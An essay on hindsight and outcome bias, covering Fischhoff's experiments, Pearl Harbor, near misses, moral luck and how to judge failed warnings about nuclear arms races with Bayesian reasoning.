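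The Gurkha story is the best-known example of hindsight bias, but it showed little of the bias in the second experiment. Students told that the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students told nothing. For two of the other three endings, students told the ending rated it slightly less likely on average than students told nothing. Fischhoff could see no reason for this other than chance. Most of the effect came from the other three stories.

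### Remembering a forecast

Students in the Gurkha experiments made no forecast before they learned the outcome. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied people who had made forecasts, using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each visit, they asked Israeli students for the probability of fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given, and then to say which of the events had happened.

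When students believed an event had happened, about three quarters of them generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers. According to that line, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would remember saying about 61%.

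This made the past look much less surprising than it had been. Of the events to which students had originally given a 5% chance, 16% happened, as far as the students knew. But they remembered giving a chance below 30% to hardly any of the events that happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth give an example of the harm this can do. Suppose a decision-maker gives some danger a 30% chance and does not prepare for it, and then it happens. She later remembers having said 50%. She concludes that she more or less expected it but failed to act, and resolves to prepare for every 50% danger in future. She will still be unprepared for the next danger she gives a 30% chance. If she had remembered her real forecast, she might have learned that her information was poor and that she should expect surprises.

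### "I said it", "it had to", "I knew it"

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three levels of the bias. *Memory distortion* is a mistake about what one said earlier ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"). *Foreseeability* is a belief about one's own powers ("I knew it would happen"). A person can show one level without another. In the earlier invented case of the hydrogen ferry, a director could correctly remember voting for the January launch and still believe, after the fire, that a hydrogen ferry was bound to burn. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which the levels responded to different influences, though they call this evidence sparse.

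Memory distortion comes largely from *knowledge updating*. When people learn an outcome, they connect it with what they already know, and memories that fit it become easier to recall than memories that don't. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen mostly had thoughts that matched the result they were given. Something similar could easily happen to a reader who knows about the Soviet test of 1949, who might immediately recall the Franck committee's points about Soviet physicists and uranium but not the American estimate, also on record, that the Soviets would need a decade.

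*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Groß and others that supports this account. In the earlier study, people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they learned the true values of *other* items of the same kind, and the same people also made better estimates of new items. So the shift in memory seems to be at least partly a side effect of learning something useful.

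A sense that the outcome was inevitable depends more on *sensemaking*, or building a causal story, and a better story produces a stronger bias. Roese and Vohs report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people thinking about the future accept that many causes could lead to many results, but when they look back they focus on the one result that occurred and look for its cause. Surprising outcomes can also produce a strong bias, provided people find an explanation that removes the surprise.

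The ferry fire would make a good story of this kind, in which an engineer warned of fire, the board ignored her, and the ferry burned. That story would omit the badly wired battery, which had nothing to do with her warning about the valves. Histories of the nuclear race can be equally neat. The United States dropped the bomb, Stalin ordered a programme two weeks later, and the Soviets had a bomb in four years. A reader of that history could easily forget that the Franck committee expected a race even after a harmless demonstration of the bomb, unless there was an agreement.

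Robert Scott's race to the South Pole shows that the story told about an outcome can change even when the outcome doesn't. Scott reached the Pole in January 1912, about five weeks after his Norwegian rivals. All five men in his party died on the way back. Scott and his last two companions died in a tent a few miles short of a depot of food and oil. Hertwig and colleagues recall that England first hailed him as a hero. Decades later the historian Roland Huntford asked why Scott's men had pulled their own sledge, which carried more than 200 pounds of equipment, and why they were not ready for the cold. These criticisms may be fair, but if all five men had come home, far fewer people would have looked for mistakes, and some would probably have praised the sledge-hauling as a sign of toughness.

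Meuer and colleagues (2022) note that hindsight bias also occurs in written work such as Wikipedia articles, so a reader who has never heard of a disaster may learn about it from a text whose author already saw it as inevitable.

*Motive* mainly affects how foreseeable an outcome seems. People like to think that the world is orderly, and they like to think well of themselves. According to Roese and Vohs, the wish to think well of themselves can make an outcome seem more or less foreseeable, depending on how much control they had. People who were in charge tend to say that nobody could have seen a failure coming, to avoid blame. Bystanders can look clever by saying that they knew, and they lose nothing by it. If a race ends in disaster, we should expect the ministers who ordered it to call the disaster unforeseeable and the retired advisers to call it obvious. Neither statement is good evidence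 of what either group thought at the time.

Disappointment can also make an outcome look foreseeable. Roese and Vohs describe how Israelis who supported Benjamin Netanyahu in the 1999 election, which he lost, showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) discuss the idea that people soften a disappointment by deciding that it was bound to happen. People in a country that has lost a technology race may likewise take comfort in thinking that their rival was always going to win, and anyone who warned early of falling behind would then look wiser than the evidence at the time justified.

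### How large is the bias?

Hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgments people made, so knowing the outcome accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those judgments. They also found that "almanac" questions, about facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects. Many laboratory studies use such questions, which have little in common with a warning about a weapon.

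Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have produced different results. They measure the effect with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 people. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who don't. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found a *d* of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, who had registered their plan in advance, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was 0.12, which would put the typical informed person above only about 55% of the uninformed.

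FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but its summary repeats a sentence from the Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may well report the same data. One clear success and one clear failure do not overturn fifty years of research on many kinds of task, but they do suggest that a short story about strangers does not produce the effect reliably. The effect should be stronger in later verdicts on a technology race, because people have had decades to forget what they thought, have a polished story to read, and often have a side to defend. Nobody has measured how much difference these conditions make.

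### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff writes in his book *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's historical study *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) strongly influenced his early work. American codebreakers had been reading secret Japanese messages before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Many people blamed Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, and some blamed President Roosevelt, for missing the signs.

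Wohlstetter borrowed the terms *signal* and *noise* from communications engineering. A signal is information that points to what is about to happen, and noise is all other information, which is irrelevant or points elsewhere. She wrote that a signal is obscure and open to conflicting readings before the event but "always crystal clear" afterwards, because we then know which disaster it was pointing to.

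In one of her examples, a message from September 1941, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report where each type of ship lay in Pearl Harbor. The message now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, which it did not attack. Suppose an officer in 1941 had thought Tokyo was 90% likely to send such a request if it planned to attack Hawaii, and 60% likely if it was only tracking the American fleet. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so if he had put the chance of an attack on Hawaii at 2% before reading the message, he should have raised it to about 3%.

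Wohlstetter's argument is as good a defense of people who heed a false warning of falling behind as it is of officials who ignore a warning of danger. The physicists who feared a German bomb in 1940 also had an ambiguous signal, the German discovery of fission, so anyone who excuses Kimmel because his signals were hidden among irrelevant ones should excuse the physicists too.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, argues that preventing the *Challenger* disaster would have cost far more than it appears to in hindsight. The space shuttle broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, had lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been warning signs about the seals, and in hindsight NASA only needed to fix them. Without hindsight, it would have had to act on every problem that looked as serious. This defence works only if there were many such problems. If the O-rings had stood out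 among the known faults, NASA could have afforded to address the worst few and would deserve the blame. So anyone who uses this argument to excuse a government for ignoring a warning about a race should find out how many other warnings looked equally serious at the time.

### A flood, before and after

Courts have to judge precautions after an accident, which makes them a useful test of hindsight. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), based on a real case. A city owned a drawbridge and had to decide whether to hire someone to watch it, in case it became blocked and caused a flood. Under the experiment's instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%.

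| What people knew | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Only what the city knew when it decided | 76% said that a flood was too unlikely to require precautions |
| The same, and that a flood had happened | 57% said that the city was negligent |
| The same, and that a flood had happened, with an instruction to avoid hindsight bias | 56% said that the city was negligent |

Roughly a quarter of the people in the city's position thought the danger great enough to act on, but more than half of those who knew about the flood thought the city should have acted. The city could therefore have made the same choice as about three quarters of reasonable people in its place and still have lost in court. A public inquiry into an ignored warning about a race also judges the decision after the outcome is known, usually without a standard as clear as 10%.

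### When the disaster does not come

If hindsight makes a disaster look obvious, it should also make a disaster that never happened look absurd, and the people who warned of it look hysterical, but the evidence for this is weaker. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% of the students in the Nixon study generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually gave. Two of the groups, made up of the same students, mostly made the opposite error. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that news of something not happening may make less of an impression. If so, most people may forget warnings of disasters that never happen.

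It may be different when the absence of disaster is a famous event that people already have an explanation for. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments came close to war, until the Soviets agreed to withdraw the missiles. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts on international politics to judge how likely a peaceful ending had been from day to day during the crisis, and how likely the more violent endings had been.

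Some of the experts had to consider different kinds of violent ending separately, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, or conventional war and nuclear war. These experts gave the violent endings as a whole a higher probability, though their theories of deterrence and the facts of the crisis had not changed. Peace seemed less inevitable to them after they had looked more closely at how the crisis could have gone wrong.

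The experts' probabilities also stopped adding up to 100%. For example, an expert might say that peace had an 80% chance on a particular day, then imagine each kind of war separately and give the wars a combined 40%, for a total of 120%. At least one of her numbers is too high, but it is not obvious which. She may have overrated peace because she knows that it happened, or overrated war because she has just pictured it in detail. These exercises swayed experts who disliked simple theories more than experts who liked them, so those who were more open-minded about history gave less consistent estimates.

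### Is it wrong to learn from the outcome?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) that much of what psychologists count as an error is rational. People are usually unsure how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Strongly supported conclusions generally turn out true more often than weakly supported ones, so learning that a conclusion was true gives people some reason to think the evidence for it was strong.

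Suppose a historian reads the papers that were available in Washington in June 1945, and does not yet know when the Soviets tested a bomb. She cannot decide whether the papers supported an 80% or only a 30% chance of a Soviet bomb within five years. She finds both readings equally plausible, so her estimate is halfway between them, at 55%. Then she learns that the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. This was more likely on the first reading, so by Bayes' rule the odds for that reading become 80 to 30, a probability of about 73%. Her estimate of the chance that the papers supported rises to about 66%.

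She has raised it by 11 points, very close to the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment, without making any mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth conceded in principle that such a rise can be justified. They imagined someone who draws two red and two blue balls from an urn of unknown contents and then draws another blue one. Before the fifth draw he should have put the chance of blue at 50%, and afterwards he should think that it had been higher. (If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the right figure is 57%.) They were still convinced that people usually raise their estimates by more than is justified, but this is hard to prove for a unique event such as a war, because nobody knows the correct figure.

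Hedden's argument can explain most of the first experiment's results, including those from the groups that heard a false ending, since these groups had no reason to doubt it. It can also explain much of the Nixon results. A student who has forgotten her forecast and thinks herself a reasonable judge of politics is right to guess that she gave a fairly high probability to an event that happened.

Other results are much harder to explain in this way. Netanyahu's supporters and opponents learned the same election result, so their bias probably did not differ because they had learned different things from it. Roese and Vohs also report that people find an outcome more foreseeable after giving two explanations of it than after giving ten, because two are easier to think of. Yet having ten explanations is, if anything, more reason to think the outcome was likely. The argument also does not excuse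 a student who mistakes her reconstructed forecast for a real memory and concludes that the past rarely surprised her.

Blank and colleagues explain that that failure to notice has been central to the case for calling the effect a bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff likewise says the bias arises when people do not realise how much an event has changed their view of the world. By this definition, he and Hedden disagree less than the title of Hedden's paper suggests.

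Even rational updating does not show that anyone deserves blame. The historian may be right that the papers of June 1945 supported a 66% probability of a Soviet bomb, but she needed the 1949 test to see this, and an official reading them in 1945 did not have that result. If a careful reader at the time would have said 55%, an official who said 55% was not negligent. Roese and Vohs similarly argue that hindsight is useful for deciding what to do next but misleading for judging the skill of people who did not have it.

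### Considering the opposite

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In the flood experiment, instructing people to avoid the bias lowered the share who found the city negligent only from 57% to 56%. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence also warns that briefing people about the bias does not remove it. This matters for the CIA because its overseers regularly ask, after a surprise, why its analysts failed to see it coming. Written forecasts avoid the need to rely on memory, but very few historical warnings included a numerical estimate.

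Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that people familiar with a task showed less bias, but Roese and Vohs report that a 2004 meta-analysis, which used a larger sample and defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

The remedy with the best record is to *consider the opposite*, which means explaining how a different outcome could have occurred. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. The exercise reminds people of facts that did not fit the outcome and interrupts their search for a single cause.

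A reader of the Franck Report could do the same in a few minutes. The Soviet bomb might have come several years later if there had been no spies in the Manhattan Project, or if Soviet geologists had found less uranium. Considering these possibilities makes her less likely to think that anyone who expected a longer American monopoly was a fool. To be fair, she should also consider how the forecast that a nuclear arms race would probably lead to war might have come true, for instance if an American ship had sunk a Soviet submarine off Cuba in October 1962.

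A historian who tries to reduce hindsight bias by imagining other ways an event could have turned out should stop after two or three. In several of the studies that Roese and Vohs review, people who explained two ways things could have gone differently showed less hindsight bias, but people who had to think of ten showed more. The second group found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led them to blame the difficulty on something else, such as the lighting in the room. A historian who tries to list ten ways the Cuban missile crisis could have led to war, and runs out of ideas after five, may become more certain that it was always going to end in peace.

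## Should a decision be judged by how it turned out?

A historian could avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more likely than it was, and still judge a decision unfairly by its result. This second error is called outcome bias, and people can make it even when they know the odds. Suppose a man bets his savings on a coin toss at even money and wins. Nobody would say afterwards that his chance of winning had been more than 50%, but anyone who calls the bet shrewd because it paid off is showing outcome bias.

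### An operation with an 8% risk of death

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for this bias by telling people the odds. Twenty students read 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate, and the operation succeeded. A second case was identical except that the man died. In two more, the man made the decision himself. The students were told to judge each decision by "the quality of thinking that went into it" and rated it from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

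Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated these four cases in a preregistered online study of 692 people, each of whom read only one case.

| Who decided to operate | Result | Average rating, 1988 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
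| Patient | failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both groups judged the decision to be better when the operation succeeded. In the replication, the size of this effect, *d*, was 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. In 1988, the figures were 0.53 and 0.21.

The larger effects in 2023 do not show that outcome bias has doubled or tripled since 1988. The original students rated every version, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Across all the matched cases, they gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time. People who saw only one version in 2023 had no earlier answer to repeat. The original figures are also very imprecise because they come from only twenty people. The 95% confidence interval for the patient's decision runs from −0.23 to 0.66, so that result alone is compatible with no bias. Aiyer and colleagues add that some other biases have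 looked larger when each person rated several cases, so it is hard to say how much the change of design contributed.

Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether participants gave the physician too much credit after a success or too much blame after a failure.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of their students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. In the replication, only 44 people said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count. They also showed the bias (*d* = 0.64), though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others thought the outcome *should* count. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the average answer was above 4 in all four groups. So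 most people in the replication were following a rule they accepted, and whether that was a mistake depends on whether the rule is a good one.

### Rewarding the worse decision

Baron and Hershey found that people also judge a choice by what would have happened otherwise. In another of their experiments, forty people rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of winning $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average rating for gambling was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their average rating for taking the $200 was 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

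In a technology race, nobody learns what the other choice would have led to, but many people feel sure they know. Someone convinced that Stalin would have accepted inspectors may therefore think worse of Truman's advisers, just as the raters thought worse of the man who missed $300.

In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey gave people a good reason to prefer a student who drew a losing card to one who drew a winning card. They asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, while the mix in the "mystery" deck was unknown. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black, but a mistake if it was red, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck contains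 many more.

The students then said how willing they were to let this person choose for them again. Of the 29 who read that she had won both times, 13 became more willing and one less. Of the 29 who read that she had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. So most of those who changed their minds moved towards the worse decision-maker and away from the better one. A public that picks its advisers by whose last prediction came true could easily make the same mistake.

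### Losing by one point

People also overreact to results in their own jobs. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how professional basketball coaches respond to narrow wins and losses. Winning rather than losing by one point is almost no evidence that a team is better. According to Price's article *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist, teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Yet in data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

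The university's own announcement, *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again* (BYU News), gives a larger gap. It reports that coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would make a change about 33% more likely after a loss. In both accounts, coaches made changes more often after losses. The announcement adds that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

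Coaches were even influenced by how lucky their opponents were at free throws, the unopposed shots a player takes after a foul. A coach has very little control over the other team's accuracy on these shots. But if the opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, he was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters. The effect is small, but coaches had no good reason to respond at all. A later paper, *Replication* (2023), reports the same pattern in women's and college basketball and in American football, although it has weakened over time in some cases.

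The employers of coaches behave similarly. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) examined dismissals of managers in Europe's five biggest football leagues between 2016 and 2021, using injuries to the opposing teams' key players as a measure of luck. Managers who happened to face fully fit opponents were more likely to lose their jobs, particularly when their team was below its target for the season. Bad luck raised the risk of dismissal much more than good luck lowered it.

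A coach or club board might know that a defeat was bad luck and still act to satisfy angry fans. So these studies are better evidence that people are punished for bad luck than that anyone misjudged them. Such punishment is still a problem in a technology race, because a government that believes it is falling behind faces the kind of pressure Jedelhauser and colleagues describe, and it may dismiss an adviser whose reasonable advice happened to turn out badly.

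### When luck looks like success

A near miss is an event that almost ended in disaster, and Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley study those in which chance made the difference. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argue that managers rate such events as successes and so feel safer. They distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate. In one experiment, everyone received data about past failures, but only one group also received information about near misses, so any difference between the groups' choices would come from that information.

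Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) continued this work in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using scenarios about a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, as quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions.

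An invented example shows why it is an error to judge a risk by one lucky outcome. A forecaster gives a storm a 30% chance of hitting an oil rig. The manager keeps her crew aboard, and the storm turns away during the night. A month later, the same forecaster gives another storm a 30% chance. The manager remembers that staying worked last time and feels that the real danger is lower. But the first forecast already included a 70% chance that the storm would miss. If she trusts the forecaster, the fact that the first storm missed gives her no reason to think the second is less dangerous.

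People do sometimes take a near miss as a warning. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* says the researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, where good work seems to have prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where only luck did. These are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. The manager could tell her crew that the rig had come through another storm, or that the storm would have hit them if the wind had not changed at midnight. The second description gives them more reason to leave next time.

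Some evidence also suggests that near misses do not always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha struck North Carolina instead of South Carolina. The researchers thought people who had left home for nothing might ignore the next hurricane, Fran, but found no evidence of this.

Airlines also learn from some near misses, according to research on data from 1990 to 2007 reported in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015). They improved after a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that category had caused accidents before. The second condition may not hold in a race to build a new technology, because the disaster most worth fearing may never have happened.

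If a race ends without disaster, the people who ran it will probably regard it as a success, whether they managed the danger well or were lucky. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they managed it well. They may also take greater risks in the next race, and the people who warned of danger will find it harder to get others to listen.

A warning about falling behind can also lose credit because the feared outcome never came. If Roosevelt had ignored the 1939 letter about a German bomb, Germany's 1942 decision against a full-scale programme would have spared him the consequences, and Americans might later have praised him for keeping calm. But he would have been relying on a decision Germany had not yet made.

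### When a bad result is fair evidence

Outcomes can still be useful evidence about decisions. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) asked when it is justified to judge decisions by their outcomes, and criticised research that called the practice a bias without showing that it was one. The main reason for caution about calling it a bias, which their 1988 paper had already given, is that a judge often knows less than the decision-maker did and may be able to use the result to guess what the decision-maker knew. In the surgery experiment, the students had all the relevant information, including the 8% figure, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the result.

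Suppose a government rushes a new missile into service ahead of a rival and keeps the programme's records secret. An outsider believes, from what she knows of similar programmes, that one in five is careless. She thinks a careless programme has a 30% chance of a serious accident in its first ten years, and a careful one a 5% chance.

- If there is an accident, the likelihood ratio is 30 to 5, or 6. Her prior odds that the programme was careless were 1 to 4, so her posterior odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.
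- If there is no accident, the likelihood ratio is 70 to 95, or about 0.74. Her probability that the programme was careless falls from 20% to about 16%.

An observer is right to think much worse of a government after its programme has an accident. But ten years without an accident should improve her opinion only slightly, because most careless programmes would also have gone ten years without one.

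Suppose the government opens its records after the accident, and they show that officials had tested every part and fixed every fault they found. She should go back to thinking that the programme was careful and was one of the 5% of careful programmes that have an accident. If the records of an accident-free programme showed that officials had ignored failed tests, the lack of an accident would not excuse them.

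People seldom look for records of decisions that turned out well. Baron and Hershey note that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into successful policies. They add that judging by results makes more sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people evaluating them. So officials who keep their records secret have little reason to complain when the public judges them by results, but a historian who has read the full records should give the outcome much less weight.

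Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. The ordinary version would be to argue that because careless programmes have accidents and this programme had one, it must have been careless. The outsider avoids this because she concludes only that carelessness has become more likely, and she can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. She would commit something close to the fallacy if she forgot how rare carelessness was. If only one programme in fifty were careless, the same accident would raise her estimate of the probability that this one was careless to just 11%.

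Baron and Hershey also think it is fair to use outcomes to improve the next decision. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to try that deck again, but a red card from an ordinary deck is not, because everyone already knows what that one contains. Similarly, if an accident shows that a type of missile is more dangerous than anyone had thought, the government should change its plans, even if it could not have known this when it made them.

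### Moral luck

Some people would say that results matter for another reason, even when everyone agrees about what the decision-maker knew. In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* for cases where our moral judgment of a person depends on things outside his control. Thomas Nagel's reply gives the example of a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret, although he has done the same thing.

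Nagel also applied the idea to politics. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain agreed to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. Nagel suggested that if Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but we would not remember Munich as a great moral disaster. Nagel saw no easy solution, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control, but if we ignored everything that depends on luck, there might be very little left to judge.

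Baron and Hershey say that it generally makes sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse. We seldom know exactly what a person knew when making a decision, and the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Even when we do know, a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others. Because blame can reasonably depend on results, Baron and Hershey asked their students about the quality of thinking and avoided the word "responsible", which can refer to blame.

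Williams's main example is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether a choice was justified. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams argued that only success as a painter could justify the choice, and the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. A leader who gambles on winning a technology race might likewise say that victory will justify the risk. But even if Williams is right, his argument does not help the next painter decide whether to leave, who still cannot predict his own success.

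Suppose two defence ministers approve identical warhead stores on the same evidence, each after a careful review that puts the risk of an explosion at 1%. The first minister's store explodes and kills four hundred people, and the second's never does. The explosion may mean that the first minister owes the families an apology and his resignation. But a prime minister who has read both reviews and wants advice about a third store has no reason to prefer the second minister's judgment.

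## What does a catastrophe that did not happen tell us?

As with the second minister's warhead store, the disaster people feared from the nuclear arms race has so far not happened. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Several eminent people had been sure that disaster would come. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years.

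### Prophecies that failed

Mueller (2018), a political scientist who believes people have exaggerated the nuclear danger since 1945, collects forecasts like Snow's. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. The strategist Herman Kahn called it "most unlikely" that people could live through decades of an uncontrolled arms race. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international politics, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

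Mueller concludes that "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated".

Some of these forecasts did worse than others. Russell's had a date and three clear outcomes, none of which occurred, so it was wrong unless his clause about the unforeseeable applies. Morgenthau gave no date, so nothing that has happened yet could prove him wrong. Kahn's forecast was about an *uncontrolled* race, and from 1963 the superpowers signed agreements that controlled parts of it.

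Snow's certainty also had a condition, which Mueller's summary omits. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow told his audience that they could either restrict nuclear weapons or see some of them explode. Three years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground nuclear tests. This is only a partial defence of Snow, because most of the race he described went ahead without the explosions he had warned of. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing, and China tested a bomb in 1964, much as he had feared.

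Who made the list also matters, because a sceptic looking for failed prophecies will find the most extreme ones. The campaigners of 1946 similarly had a reason to release a report that looked prescient. Four overconfident men tell us little about more careful people who warned of the same danger.

### One outcome, two forecasts

Suppose a warner gives a disaster a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%. If no disaster happens, the likelihood ratio for the warner's figure against the sceptic's is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. Someone who initially thought each figure equally likely to be the better one should now give the warner's about a 41% chance. If the disaster happens, the ratio is 30 to 1 in the warner's favour, and the same person should raise that chance to about 97%.

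The table repeats the calculation for other warners, always against a sceptic who said 1% and always from even odds.

| Warner's probability of disaster | Likelihood ratio if there is no disaster | Chance that the warner had the better figure | Likelihood ratio if there is a disaster | Chance that the warner had the better figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 100 | 99% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 95 | 99% |
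| 70% | 0.30 | 23% | 70 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.71 | 41% | 30 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% | 10 | 91% |

Survival refutes someone who said catastrophe was certain, but it is only weak evidence against someone who put the chance at 30%, because that person also thought survival was more likely.

The warner loses credibility when no disaster happens, so this reasoning does not let her win whatever the outcome. If she starts with even odds of being right, the overall chance of a disaster is 15.5%. In those cases her credibility rises to 97%, and in the other 84.5% it falls to 41%, which averages out at the 50% she started with. The small losses add up. If she gives the same 30% warning about ten unrelated dangers and none of them happens, the ratios multiply to about 0.03, which is low enough that people should stop listening to her.

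*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes a 2005 survey in which the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ranged from 0 to 100%. The most common answer, 1–9%, came from only 18 people.

The ten years passed without an attack, which refuted anyone who had put the chance at 100%. An expert who had said 50% lost some credibility relative to one who had said 5%, but could easily have been the better judge. The first had given "no attack" a probability of 0.50 and the second 0.95, a ratio of about 0.53. An expert who had said 0% made a much bolder claim than the one who had said 5%, yet gained almost nothing on them, with a ratio of 1.05.

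### Threatening a war to prevent a worse one

Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and some people who dreaded a nuclear race concluded that it should use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. The record is more complicated for both Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the plutonium bomb, than in popular accounts, which often say that the two men wanted a preventive war.

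Russell argued in the years after 1945 that the West should press Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy and should be ready to fight if it refused. When newspapers reported in November 1948 that he had called for war, he wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged an immediate one, but had wanted the democracies to be willing to use force and to make this plain to Russia. In 1953 he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted it. He said he had expected the Russians to give way, and he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

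Von Neumann's best-known remark, that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow he would ask why not today, comes from a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, so he could not confirm or correct it. In 1955 he told a Senate committee that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people, but that statement does not propose an attack. An online essay, *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, credits him with a plan to make the Soviet Union choose between inspection and destruction, but it gives no source. He probably favoured striking early, though the evidence for what he proposed is second-hand.

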